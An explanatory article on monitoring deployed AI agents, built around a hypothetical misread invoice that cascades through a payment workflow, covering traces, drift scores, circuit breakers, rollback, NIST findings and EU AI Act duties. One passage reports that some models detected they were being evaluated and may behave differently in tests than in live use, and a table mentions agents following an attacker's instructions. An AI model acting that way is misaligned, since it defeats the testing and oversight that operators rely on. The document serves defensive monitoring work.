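# Monitoring deployed AI agents and reviewing anomalies to prevent cascading failures

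## What it means to monitor a deployed agent, and what a cascading failure is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) chooses actions, such as running code, editing a customer record or sending an email, and carries them out through tools. A deployed agent is one that an organisation has put to real work. Monitoring it means measuring what it does there, so that a person or a program can step in when something goes wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" broadly, for any measurement of a system in at least partial operation. The noun "monitor" here means only software that scores or checks an agent's behaviour and can raise an alert or stop the run.

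An agent may make a mistaken payment or delete the wrong file before anyone reads its output, whereas a person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial loss, safety risks and breakdowns in critical processes among the possible results.

### One invoice, five steps

Agents often work inside a workflow, a set of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Agents may do some of the steps, while ordinary software or people do the rest.

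In a hypothetical case, a company in the United States orders parts from a supplier in Toronto for 48,000 Canadian dollars. The invoice shows "$48,000", with "CAD" in small print at the foot of the page. The agent that reads the invoice records the currency as US dollars.

| Step | What happens | What the software reports | The state of things afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | The agent extracts supplier, order number, amount and currency | Success, no empty fields | One wrong field in one record |
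| 2. Match it to an order | The agent finds the order and compares supplier, order number and amount; 48,000 equals 48,000 | Success, match found | The wrong record now carries an approval |
| 3. Post it to the ledger | The accounting software accepts an entry for 48,000 US dollars | Success, entry saved | The books overstate what the company owes |
| 4. Schedule payment | The bank's system accepts a transfer of 48,000 US dollars | Success, transfer scheduled | Too much money is due to leave the account |
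| 5. Write to the supplier | The agent sends a message that confirms the sum | Success, message sent | An outside party holds the wrong figure in writing |

At 0.72 US dollars to the Canadian dollar, the invoice is worth 34,560 US dollars, so the company overpays by 13,440 US dollars even though five steps have reported success.

Steps three to five act correctly on a false record. Step two is harder to classify. The agent had the order open, and the order states the currency, but the check was designed to compare only the numbers and not the units. That could count as a second fault or only as a missing safeguard. Here, a fault means the first thing that goes wrong, so it belongs to step one. But step two arguably did more to let the payment through, because anyone who looks at the payment later sees an invoice marked as a match. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review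 of medical agents, describes the same pattern in hospitals, where one agent's error "becomes another agent's trusted input".

To find out afterwards what happened, the company needs a trace, which is an ordered record of every model call, tool call, message and result in one run. A trace consists of spans, which are timed entries for single operations, such as a tool call, each linked to the entry that caused it. The trace of this run might hold one span for the whole run, five beneath it for the steps, and another under the first step for the call to the language model that misread the page. Each span has a start time, an end time and a status. It can also hold the inputs and outputs, if the company chooses to store them. Without them, the trace of this run would look the same as that of a sound one. But storing them raises a privacy problem, because invoices contain bank details. Participants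 in the workshops behind the NIST report asked how anyone could review system logs and still preserve privacy.

### Faults, anomalies and silent failures

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from a rule or from the agent's usual pattern, whether or not it proves harmful. Anomalies and faults do not always coincide, which causes much of the difficulty in monitoring. If the company has paid this supplier in Canadian dollars for three years, a transfer in US dollars is an anomaly, and a monitor with access to the payment history could flag it. But the anomaly is harmless if the supplier has changed its billing currency. And if this is the supplier's first invoice, there is no history to depart from, so the fault produces no anomaly of this sort.

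The invoice run is also a silent failure, meaning that it ended with a wrong result but no error message. Programming agents fail silently too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined agent-written code that passed its tests but remained open to attack. In 36 of the failures, the agent had attempted a defence but got it wrong, and 33 of those involved input handling. On one of the study's risk scores, these faulty defences averaged 17.7, compared with 10.7 where the agent had left the defence out. These figures come from one collection of failures and don't show how often agents in general fail this way. The faulty defences resemble step two of the invoice run, where a check ran but checked the wrong thing.

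### When a failure cascades

A cascading failure is one in which a single fault spreads to dependent steps and does more harm than it would have done if somebody had stopped it early. If somebody had caught the wrong currency at step two, correcting the field would have taken a minute. After step three, an accountant has to reverse an entry, and after step four, the company may have to ask its supplier for a refund. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an invented fact can lead to a wrong tool call and then influence later steps, and its criteria for severity include reversibility and the chance of detection before harm. As the invoice moves through the steps, the error becomes harder to reverse and less likely to be detected before it does harm.

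Security teams are most likely to encounter the definition of cascading failure from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners and released on 9 December 2025, includes "Cascading Failures" as item ASI08 (OWASP, 2025). OWASP's summary figure describes this as one fault or hostile act spreading through connected agents, "amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". The copy of the figure in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck for NIST by the list's co-lead John Sotiropoulos (2026), is still marked "Release Candidate", but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* uses the same wording.

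OWASP's definition requires a single origin, spread between agents, and growing harm. Other works that use the same OWASP item, ASI08, apply different criteria. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of recorded agent failures, applies it when a fault travels beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet", and does not require the harm to grow. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), which turns the OWASP items into rules for auditing traces, requires proof that the same faulty content spread beyond one agent and kept diverting the task.

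These differences affect which failures count as cascades. If five separate agents process the invoice, the case fits all three definitions. If one agent does all five steps in a single session, the case no longer fits OWASP's wording, read literally, although the company loses the same 13,440 dollars. That is a reason to define cascades by dependent steps, regardless of how many agents carry them out. The registry's mention of sessions is also useful, because an agent with lasting memory might store the note "this supplier bills in US dollars" and mishandle next month's invoice too.

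A cascade can be easy to notice. In an example from Sotiropoulos's slides, one of a company's cyber defence agents mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. The defence agents downstream accept the alert as authoritative and escalate through automated procedures, which shut down services and isolate parts of the network, and everybody notices. SC Media's account of the OWASP list names rapid propagation and spread between tenants (separate customers who share one system) among the symptoms of a cascade. Those symptoms would help an engineer recognise the outage, but they would be little help with the invoice, which moves at the speed of a normal run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this quieter kind of cascade as a chain of errors that spreads silently, often with broader consequences at each step.

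### Why testing before release leaves gaps

The company should have tested its invoice agents before deploying them, but two things would have limited what it learned.

The same input can lead to different outputs. A language model builds its text piece by piece, and the software usually picks each piece at random from several likely options. An agent may therefore read the small print on a page correctly on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. Suppose it misreads the currency on one Canadian invoice in 200, and that the misreadings are independent. A test on 50 such invoices would show no fault about 78% of the time (0.995 to the power of 50). A company that handles 2,000 of them a month would have about ten misreadings a month.

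Conditions also change. Suppliers redesign their invoices, and vendors replace the model underneath the agent. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check, before each new feature goes into use, that someone can monitor it. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in live use. The NIST report treats monitoring as a complement to testing and calls for using what monitors find to improve the tests.

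A company might instead restrict what its agents can do, for instance by capping payments. Madhulika Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at Partnership on AI, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that relying on constraints alone means assuming that people can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. That seems right, but an experienced accountant could have predicted the currency fault, and a fixed rule in step two (refuse the match if the currencies differ) would stop it more simply than any monitor. The case for monitoring therefore depends on how many faults remain after somebody has written the obvious rules, which will differ from one workflow to the next.

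### What ordinary software monitoring misses

Companies monitored their software long before they had agents. Engineers watch for crashes, slow responses and error codes, the numbers a server returns when it can't fulfil a request. According to the NIST report, the software industry was settling on shared practices for quality control throughout a program's life by 2008, and tools for monitoring machine-learning systems followed. Rao and colleagues judge that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

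Their report sorts monitoring into six categories, and two of them explain the gap. Operational monitoring checks whether the system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, while functionality monitoring checks whether it continues to work as intended. The invoice run passes the operational checks because every server responded quickly and the ledger accepted a well-formed entry. An accounting program can reject a payment with letters in the amount field, but it can't detect that a valid "USD" should have been "CAD" unless someone gives it the original invoice or the order to compare.

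This mattered less with conventional software, because a program that does the same thing every time tends to fail in ways that engineers can reproduce and then write a rule for. Robert Hommes, the founder of the monitoring company Moyai, argues in The Next Web's *AI agent reliability requires a new model of observability* that this approach fails with agents because the tools record a success when the business experiences a failure. He proposes looking first for whatever is different and only then asking whether it is wrong, instead of adding another rule after each new failure. Hommes sells this kind of product, so his claims deserve some skepticism, but his description of the gap agrees with NIST's. His remedy is more doubtful, because it depends on faults looking different, and the misread currency on a supplier's first invoice doesn't look different.

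### From record to repair

In outline, monitoring runs as a loop: record, score, alert, review, then halt or repair.

For the invoice, recording means keeping the trace, including the original page. Scoring means examining the trace with a monitor, which could be a simple rule, a comparison with past payments, or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output or trace). Here a judge might reread the page and find the CAD that the first agent missed, or it might miss it too, particularly if both run on the same model. A score past some limit raises an alert, which a person reviews after triage, when alerts are sorted by urgency. If the reviewer agrees that the currency is wrong, the first step is containment, which means holding the payment so that the fault spreads no further. The next is repair, which means reversing the ledger entry and sending a corrected letter. Returning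 to the state before the faulty step is called a rollback, and it is possible for every step here except the email.

The repair also requires searching both backwards and forwards. The method in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* starts from a message between agents and uses the trace's identifier and timestamps to work back to where the fault entered. It then follows the links forward to whatever received the fault. Without the forward search, the company might fix the payment but leave the false entry in its books.

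The value of an alert depends on how much time is left to act on it. If the run ends at ten in the morning and the bank sends transfers at midnight, a reviewer has fourteen hours to stop them. If the bank pays at once, the reviewer can only try to get a refund. Organisations are often unprepared to respond to alerts. One workshop participant in the NIST report found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Automating the response would save time, but it can also cause harm. In the example from Sotiropoulos's slides, the fault was a false alert, and the automatic response to it did the damage.

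### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how well the loop works comes from mathematical models, experiments and studies of people at work. Mathematical models can show how far a fault should spread under stated assumptions, such as a fixed chance that each step passes it on, but not whether a real workflow meets those assumptions. In experiments, researchers can plant faults and count how many a monitor misses, though the tasks are usually tidier than those in an accounts department. Studies of people at work show how reviewers handle alerts when they are busy or bored, but the habits of one workplace may not carry over to another.

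Incident reports come closest to real harm, but they are also the easiest to read too much into. *The Agent Incident Registry* assigns OWASP's codes to 451 records, 350 of which have more than one code. It states that the result is an index of documented mechanisms, not an estimate of real-world risk. A registry can only include failures that somebody noticed and recorded, so an overpayment like the one in the invoice example might never appear in one.

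## What is measured, and where monitors are placed

A company can notice a failure only if something it measures changes when the failure happens. Most of the usual measurements would not have changed when the misread Canadian invoice went through.

### Four layers of metrics

Common metrics fall into four layers: operations (how the software runs), behaviour (what the agent does), outcome (whether the result is right), and workflow (whether the steps are consistent with one another).

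| Metric | What it measures | A fault it reveals | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operations** | | | |
| Latency | Time from request to result | A tool that hangs | A wrong answer that arrives on time |
| Tool errors | Share of tool calls that return an error | An expired password | A valid call with a wrong value in it |
| Retries | Repeated attempts at the same call | An unstable tool | A wrong action that works first time |
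| Step count | Model and tool calls per run | An agent stuck in a loop | A wrong run of normal length |
| Cost | Money spent per run | A runaway task | A cheap mistake |
| **Behaviour** | | | |
| Tool mix | Share of calls that go to each tool | A new model that prefers a different tool | The right tool with the wrong input |
| Escalation rate | Share of runs that the agent hands to a person | Inputs that the agent can't handle | Confident mistakes |
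| Out-of-scope actions | Attempts to go beyond the agent's permissions | An agent that follows an attacker's instructions | Harm done within its permissions |
| **Outcome** | | | |
| Task success | Share of runs that pass a test or a review | Plain failures | Whatever the test leaves out |
| Judged faithfulness | Whether the output claims only what its sources support, in the opinion of a person or model judge | Invented facts | A faithful copy of a false source |
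| Later reversals | Share of finished actions that somebody later undoes | Silent failures that came to light | Silent failures that didn't |
| **Workflow** | | | |
| Reconciliation totals | The gap between two records that should agree | Lost or altered entries | An error that both records share |
| Duplicates | Items that go through twice | A retry that repeats a payment | Repeats under a new reference number |
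| Stale inputs | Age of the data when a step uses it | A decision based on last month's price | Fresh data that is wrong |

The operations metrics are easy to collect because most software already produces them, and they work well for detecting faults that make a run longer or noisier. If an agent keeps calling a broken tool, its retries, step count and cost will show the problem within minutes, but the invoice run would not have changed any of these metrics.

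AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, states that subtle drift first appears in the behaviour layer, in signs such as a slowly rising escalation rate or a gradual move towards less capable tools. AWS gives no data for this and recommends its own anomaly-detection service, but the reasoning is plausible, because an agent may well change how it works before anyone can tell that its results have become worse. However, a falling escalation rate can be worse news than a rising one. For example, if a new model hands fewer invoices to people, it may have become better at reading them, or it may no longer detect which ones it can't read.

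Outcome metrics come closest to what the company cares about, but they need a correct answer to compare against. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues in the NIST report, correct answers for live systems are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. In the invoice case, the company has to wait for the supplier to point out the overpayment, which it may never do. Later reversals have the same weakness as a metric, because a company that never looks for its mistakes will reverse few decisions even if many are wrong.

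The workflow layer is the layer most likely to catch a cascade, but only if the two records being compared come from separate sources. At the end of the month, the company's ledger and bank statement both show 48,000 US dollars paid to the supplier, because both figures came from the same misread field. The supplier's own statement, which lists 48,000 Canadian dollars, would reveal the gap of 13,440 US dollars.

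Duplicate transactions are also worth measuring in any workflow that involves money. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and the bank's system makes the transfer, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent's request times out. The agent tries again and succeeds. The supplier has now been paid twice, but the operations metrics record one timeout and one success, which looks like a healthy recovery.

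### What OpenTelemetry records

A company that uses agents from several vendors needs common names for these measurements to compare them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains shared formats for data about running software, has been developing such names for generative AI. It calls them semantic conventions, and they specify the name and contents of each field in a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates them with the Copilot coding assistant in the editor VS Code. The trace has an "invoke_agent" span at the top, with a "chat" span beneath it for each call to the language model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. Copilot also sends statistics on how long model calls take and how many tokens they use. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and vendors usually charge by the token.

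OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every span for an agent's run to carry the type of operation and the model's provider. It also requires an error type if the operation ended in an error, and the agent's name and version if the application supplies them. Token counts and the reason the model stopped writing are recommended. The messages, the agent's standing instructions and the definitions of its tools are optional and recorded only if someone switches them on. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data.

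With the default settings, a company can calculate the tool mix and all five operations metrics, using token counts and the vendor's prices for cost. It can detect that an agent called a forbidden tool, but not that the agent used a permitted tool to write to a forbidden recipient, because the recipient's address is part of the content. It can't judge faithfulness. The workflow metrics mostly need data from the ledger and the bank, which these conventions don't cover.

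The conventions have separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that replied. If a vendor replaces an agent's model and reports the new name, an engineer can check whether a change in the agent's behaviour began on the same day.

The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them into their own repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. In May, Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found no public timeline for making them stable.

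Monitors that rely on OpenTelemetry's field names can break when those names change. Greptime's version history shows that version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". After an upgrade, a monitor that counts errors by provider under the old name would find no matching records, and a dashboard could easily display that as zero errors. OpenTelemetry tries to prevent this by telling developers of existing tools to keep the old names until the user opts in to the new ones. As a result, two agents in one workflow may use different names for the same thing. Later versions added useful features for workflows, including a record of evaluation results in 1.38 and an operation for invoking a whole workflow in 1.41.

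### Four ways to flag an anomaly

Monitoring requires a way to decide which values of a metric are anomalous. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as "hold any payment whose currency differs from the order's" or "alert if more than 5% of tool calls fail". Fixed rules use few resources, run quickly and are easy to explain to an auditor. However, they catch only problems that someone anticipated, and a limit on a single value will miss a slow change that stays within it.

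A drift score compares a whole distribution with an earlier one. A common choice is the population stability index (PSI), which credit analysts use to check whether today's loan applicants resemble those on whom they built a scoring model. For each category, take the new share a and the old share e, and add up:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the invoice agent used to make 70% of its tool calls to the order database, 20% to the supplier file and 10% to a web search, and the split is now 50/20/30.

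| Tool | Old share (e) | New share (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
| Supplier file | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web search | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1.099 | 0.220 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.287** |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.29 is worth investigating. Most of it comes from the web searches, because tripling a small share adds more to the score than trimming a large one. Reviewers can't tell from the score whether the change is bad. The agent may be searching the web for suppliers' bank details that it should take from the company's own file, which would be alarming, or the company may have taken on many new suppliers.

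The rule of thumb also doesn't account for sample size. With three tools and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 2 divided by the number of new calls. That is a negligible 0.001 for 2,000 calls but 0.1 for 20, so an agent that makes few calls can reach the "moderate" range even if its behavior hasn't changed.

Both drift scores and control charts need a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent and updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents that engineers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS argues that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look abnormal. But a rolling baseline can hide slow drift. If the tool mix above moves from 70/20/10 to 50/20/30 in ten equal weekly steps, and the monitor compares each week with the one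 before, the PSI never exceeds 0.005. Comparing the final week with the original baseline gives 0.29. It seems sensible to keep both baselines and let a person decide when to retire the original.

Control charts come from factories, where inspectors needed to notice that a machine was slowly going out of adjustment. The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) does this by adding up small excesses:

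S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the measurement at time t, k is an allowance that the chart subtracts each time, and h is the alarm limit. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of good measurements doesn't build up a negative total that would mask a later problem.

Suppose staff usually correct two invoice records a day, and the company wants to detect a rise to four. A standard choice for k is the midpoint, 3, and the company sets h at 5. The sum starts at zero.

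| Day | Corrections (x) | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

The bad first day has no lasting effect, because a quiet day follows it. The alarm on day seven comes from several days that were each only slightly high.

If corrections occur independently (a Poisson distribution), these settings produce a false alarm about once in 400 days and take about six days on average to catch a rise to four a day. A fixed rule that fires on any day with seven or more corrections produces more false alarms, about one every 220 days, and takes longer to catch the rise, about nine days. Real corrections tend to bunch, for instance when somebody clears a backlog on a Friday, which would make the CUSUM's false alarms more frequent than calculated.

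A PSI or a CUSUM chart can show that the agent has changed without identifying a single bad invoice. Like Robert Hommes's approach, they detect only changes, so they would miss an agent that has misread one Canadian invoice in 200 since its first day.

A model judge receives all or part of the trace, with written instructions such as "check every extracted field against the page", and returns a verdict or a score. It is the only one of the four methods that could find "CAD" in the small print without someone writing a rule about currencies. But it needs the content that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default, requires at least one more model call, and may return different verdicts on the same trace. A company would have to measure a judge's accuracy on traces with known faults before relying on it.

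### Before, during, after and across runs

The same check can be worth a lot or very little depending on when it runs.

| Position | Delay | Cost | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | None, because the action waits | One check per guarded action, and sound runs wait too | The action itself |
| During a run | Seconds to minutes, often a step or two | Constant processing of the trace | The steps still to come |
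| After a run | Minutes to hours | One check per run, with no slowdown | Slow consequences, such as a transfer that leaves at midnight |
| Across many runs | Days to weeks | Little per run, since counts and totals suffice | The same fault in future runs |

A company that processes 2,000 invoices a month, each in five steps, would need 10,000 checks a month to cover every step. Checking only the payment and email steps would take 4,000, and checking once after each run would take 2,000. If each check is a call to a language model, the extra checks raise the company's bill. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is already expensive.

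A monitor placed earlier may have less information to work with. One that guards the payment may receive only the proposed transfer, 48,000 US dollars to a known supplier against an approved match, which looks normal. To catch the fault, it needs the original page or the order. A monitor that runs after the email has gone out can read the whole trace and compare its first entry with its last, but it catches the fault later. Engineers deciding where to put a monitor should therefore also decide what information it receives.

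Partnership on AI uses three factors to decide how much checking an agent needs: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high when an agent has access to sensitive personal or financial data or its task affects someone's health, and low when it schedules a meeting or summarises a document. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action, and the organisation classes financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions has more of them than one that follows a set path with a few predefined tools. Partnership on AI expects failures to become subtler and more likely to cascade as affordances grow.

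The invoice agents' actions are high-stakes and hard to reverse, but the agents have few affordances because they follow five set steps. This suggests strict checks before the payment and the email, and perhaps lighter ones elsewhere.

The factors can mislead, however, if a company applies them to each step in isolation. Reading an invoice determines how much money leaves the account three steps later, even though it looks harmless and easy to undo because it only fills in one database field. It makes more sense to rate each step by the most serious action that depends on it, and by that standard reading the invoice deserves as much care as making the payment.

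Partnership on AI recommends layers of controls (before actions, during execution and across steps) because no single control catches everything. The layers add less when they miss the same faults. Two monitors that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but may still miss close to 20% if both run on the same language model and miss the same faults.

### Circuit breakers, checkpoints and rollback

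Once a monitor has flagged something, the software needs a way to stop the work and a way to go back.

A circuit breaker stops a cascading failure by halting work when too many checks fail. It is named after the electrical switch that cuts the power when too much current flows. Normally the breaker is "closed", meaning that work passes through while it counts failures. Suppose a company puts one between its ledger and its bank and sets it to trip if 5 of the last 20 payments fail a check against the original order. When it trips, it becomes "open", so new payments wait in a queue and the bank receives nothing. After a set time, say 30 minutes, it becomes "half-open" and lets a few payments through for careful inspection. If they pass, the breaker closes and the queued payments go through. If one fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

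Conventional breakers count error messages, so they would never trip on silent failures. A breaker for agents has to count something closer to the outcome, so its reliability depends on the check that supplies the count. It is also suited only to bursts of failures. If a new model starts to misread every Canadian invoice, five failures could occur within an hour and trip the breaker. But if the agent misreads one invoice in 200, the failures will almost certainly be too far apart to trip it, and the mistakes will go out.

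A breaker can also do harm by stopping sound work. Holding payments for half an hour does the company little harm, but in a hospital the pause may be dangerous, as it was in Sotiropoulos's example of the cyber defence agents. A less disruptive design sends the work to people while the breaker is open, if enough are available.

Returning a run to an earlier point requires a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the run's state at that point. It should include the records the agent has produced, the decisions it has made, the steps that remain and anything it has written to long-term memory. The natural times to save one are at the start of the run and before each action that is hard to undo.

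Suppose a reviewer spots the wrong currency in the afternoon, after the email has gone out but before the bank sends the transfer at midnight. A rollback would go like this:

1. Halt the run and anything that depends on it, beginning with the scheduled transfer.
2. Follow the trace back to the first faulty step, which is the reading of the invoice.
3. Restore the last checkpoint from before that step. A checkpoint from just before the payment won't do, because it already contains the wrong currency.
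4. Undo the effects outside the agent, latest first: send the supplier a correction, cancel the transfer, reverse the ledger entry and withdraw the match.
5. Fix the cause, or at least this field, and run the steps again. Give the new payment the same reference as the old one, so that the bank can refuse it if the cancellation failed and the first transfer went through.

Restoring a checkpoint handles only step three of that list. It puts the agent's own records back but does not affect the bank or the supplier. Step four requires a separate reversing action for each system, and somebody has to design those actions in advance.

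The fifth step can also mislead, because a language model's output varies and the agent may read the invoice correctly on the second attempt even if nobody has fixed anything. The run then looks repaired, but the same fault returns with a later invoice.

Storage also sets a limit, because a checkpoint is useful only if it still exists when somebody detects the fault. If the company learns of wrong payments from suppliers' monthly statements, it has to keep at least a month of checkpoints, including all the bank details they contain.

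### What NIST found about methods

There is no standard for agents, so none of the numbers above, such as the PSI limit of 0.25 or AWS's two to four weeks, comes from one. Rao and colleagues documented this gap in NIST AI 800-4, the report that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in March 2026.

The report draws on three online workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review of published work. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of the NIST AI Consortium. (The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The literature review started with 23 papers and followed citations to reach 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme.

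Their six categories of monitoring are functionality, operational and these four:

- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and produces good output
- security: whether it can withstand attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and policies
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors.

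The categories fit a single AI system better than a workflow. The report covers only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, so a comparison between the ledger and the supplier's statement is at the edge of its scope or just outside it. This limit is reasonable for a survey, but it excludes some of the checks that matter most for cascades.

The central finding is that people who want to monitor AI systems lack trusted guidelines, standards and tools for doing so. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Participants also asked how to set baselines and which deviations should trigger a review, both of which were assumed in the PSI and CUSUM examples above. The timing of monitoring was also unsettled, and one person asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants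 reported trouble with logs scattered across many machines and with the cost of monitoring long agent tasks.

Rao and colleagues reported what experts said in the spring of 2025, working from notes rather than recordings. They didn't test any monitoring methods, so their report can show only that practitioners had no agreed basis for trusting the existing ones, not that those methods fail. Some of the gap may be due to differences in vocabulary. The report cites a suggestion that useful methods already exist in research that frames the problem differently, and control charts seem to be an example.

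### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will require monitoring of some AI systems, whether or not the methods have matured. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields where a stand-alone system can be high-risk. AI built into certain regulated products can also be high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, while one that pays a company's suppliers probably wouldn't.

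For high-risk systems, the Act requires four things that bear on monitoring:

- Logging: the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the providers who supply it and the deployers who use it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases.
- Oversight: providers must design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it, and deployers must assign competent people to do this.
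- Monitoring after sale: providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, according to a written plan.
- Incident reports: providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for deaths and for the most disruptive cases.

A "serious incident" is, roughly, one that causes a death, seriously harms health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches fundamental rights. A long series of small errors could do a lot of damage without any one of them meeting this definition.

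The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed much of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates. The requirements for high-risk systems in the listed fields apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by another law firm, White & Case, says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains the rules on logging and oversight. The duties to monitor systems after sale and report incidents are in a different chapter. They also apply to high-risk systems, so in practice they probably take effect on the same dates, though this is an inference.

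The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also change who receives some reports. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, it will usually report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The Commission must also publish guidance on the plan for monitoring after sale, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first group of providers' duties begin.

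## Mathematical models of how faults spread between steps

Few companies can strictly check every step, so it helps to know how far a fault at each step would spread. Mathematical models can estimate this before a fault occurs. The simplest model uses only one number, the probability that a step is correct.

### Steps in series

Suppose a workflow has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and a run is sound only if all its steps are right. If errors are also independent, so that an error in one step makes errors elsewhere neither more nor less likely, then

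P(sound run) = pⁿ

If p is 0.99, the five-step invoice run would be sound about 95% of the time, and a 50-step run about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605).

A monitor that catches 80% of errors and repairs them before the next step reads anything cuts the chance that a step leaves an error behind from 1% to 0.2%. Over 50 steps, about 90% of runs are then sound (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905). Without a monitor, the agents would have to make a fifth as many errors to get the same result. The benefit depends heavily on immediate repair, because if the monitor finds an error ten steps later, those ten steps may already have used it.

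*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of work, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The paper presents this model as a baseline for comparison with real agents, and describes the evidence for a constant failure rate as only suggestive.

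### Where independence fails

Steps in a real workflow usually share something, such as a language model or a supplier file, so whatever causes an error in one step may well cause an error in another.

Shared difficulty of this sort can make long runs more reliable than pⁿ predicts. Suppose nine invoices in ten are easy, and the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, while the tenth is hard, and it gets each step right only 90.9% of the time. The average is still 99% per step, but about 86% of 50-step runs would be sound instead of 60%, because most of the errors fall in the runs on hard invoices, which almost always fail. Dependence can also make long runs less reliable. If the error rate climbs steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the fiftieth, perhaps because the agent has a growing amount of text to track, only about 36% of runs are sound.

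*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the formula with a benchmark of simulated online services, in which models complete up to 20 subtasks, each building on the last. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks when given them one at a time. The formula therefore predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on the nine sets of full-length tasks used for the comparison, the predicted and actual pass rates agreed for chains of two subtasks but differed by 33 percentage points for chains of 20.

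Part of that gap comes from the grading. A chain passed if the last subtask and the earlier results it depended on were right, so an agent could pass despite some mistakes in other subtasks. The sample was also small, with only eleven different chains of 20 subtasks, and the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 45.5% to 90.9%. Still, the benchmark doesn't support the idea that each extra step multiplies the risk by a fixed amount.

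*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Its alternative is that runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

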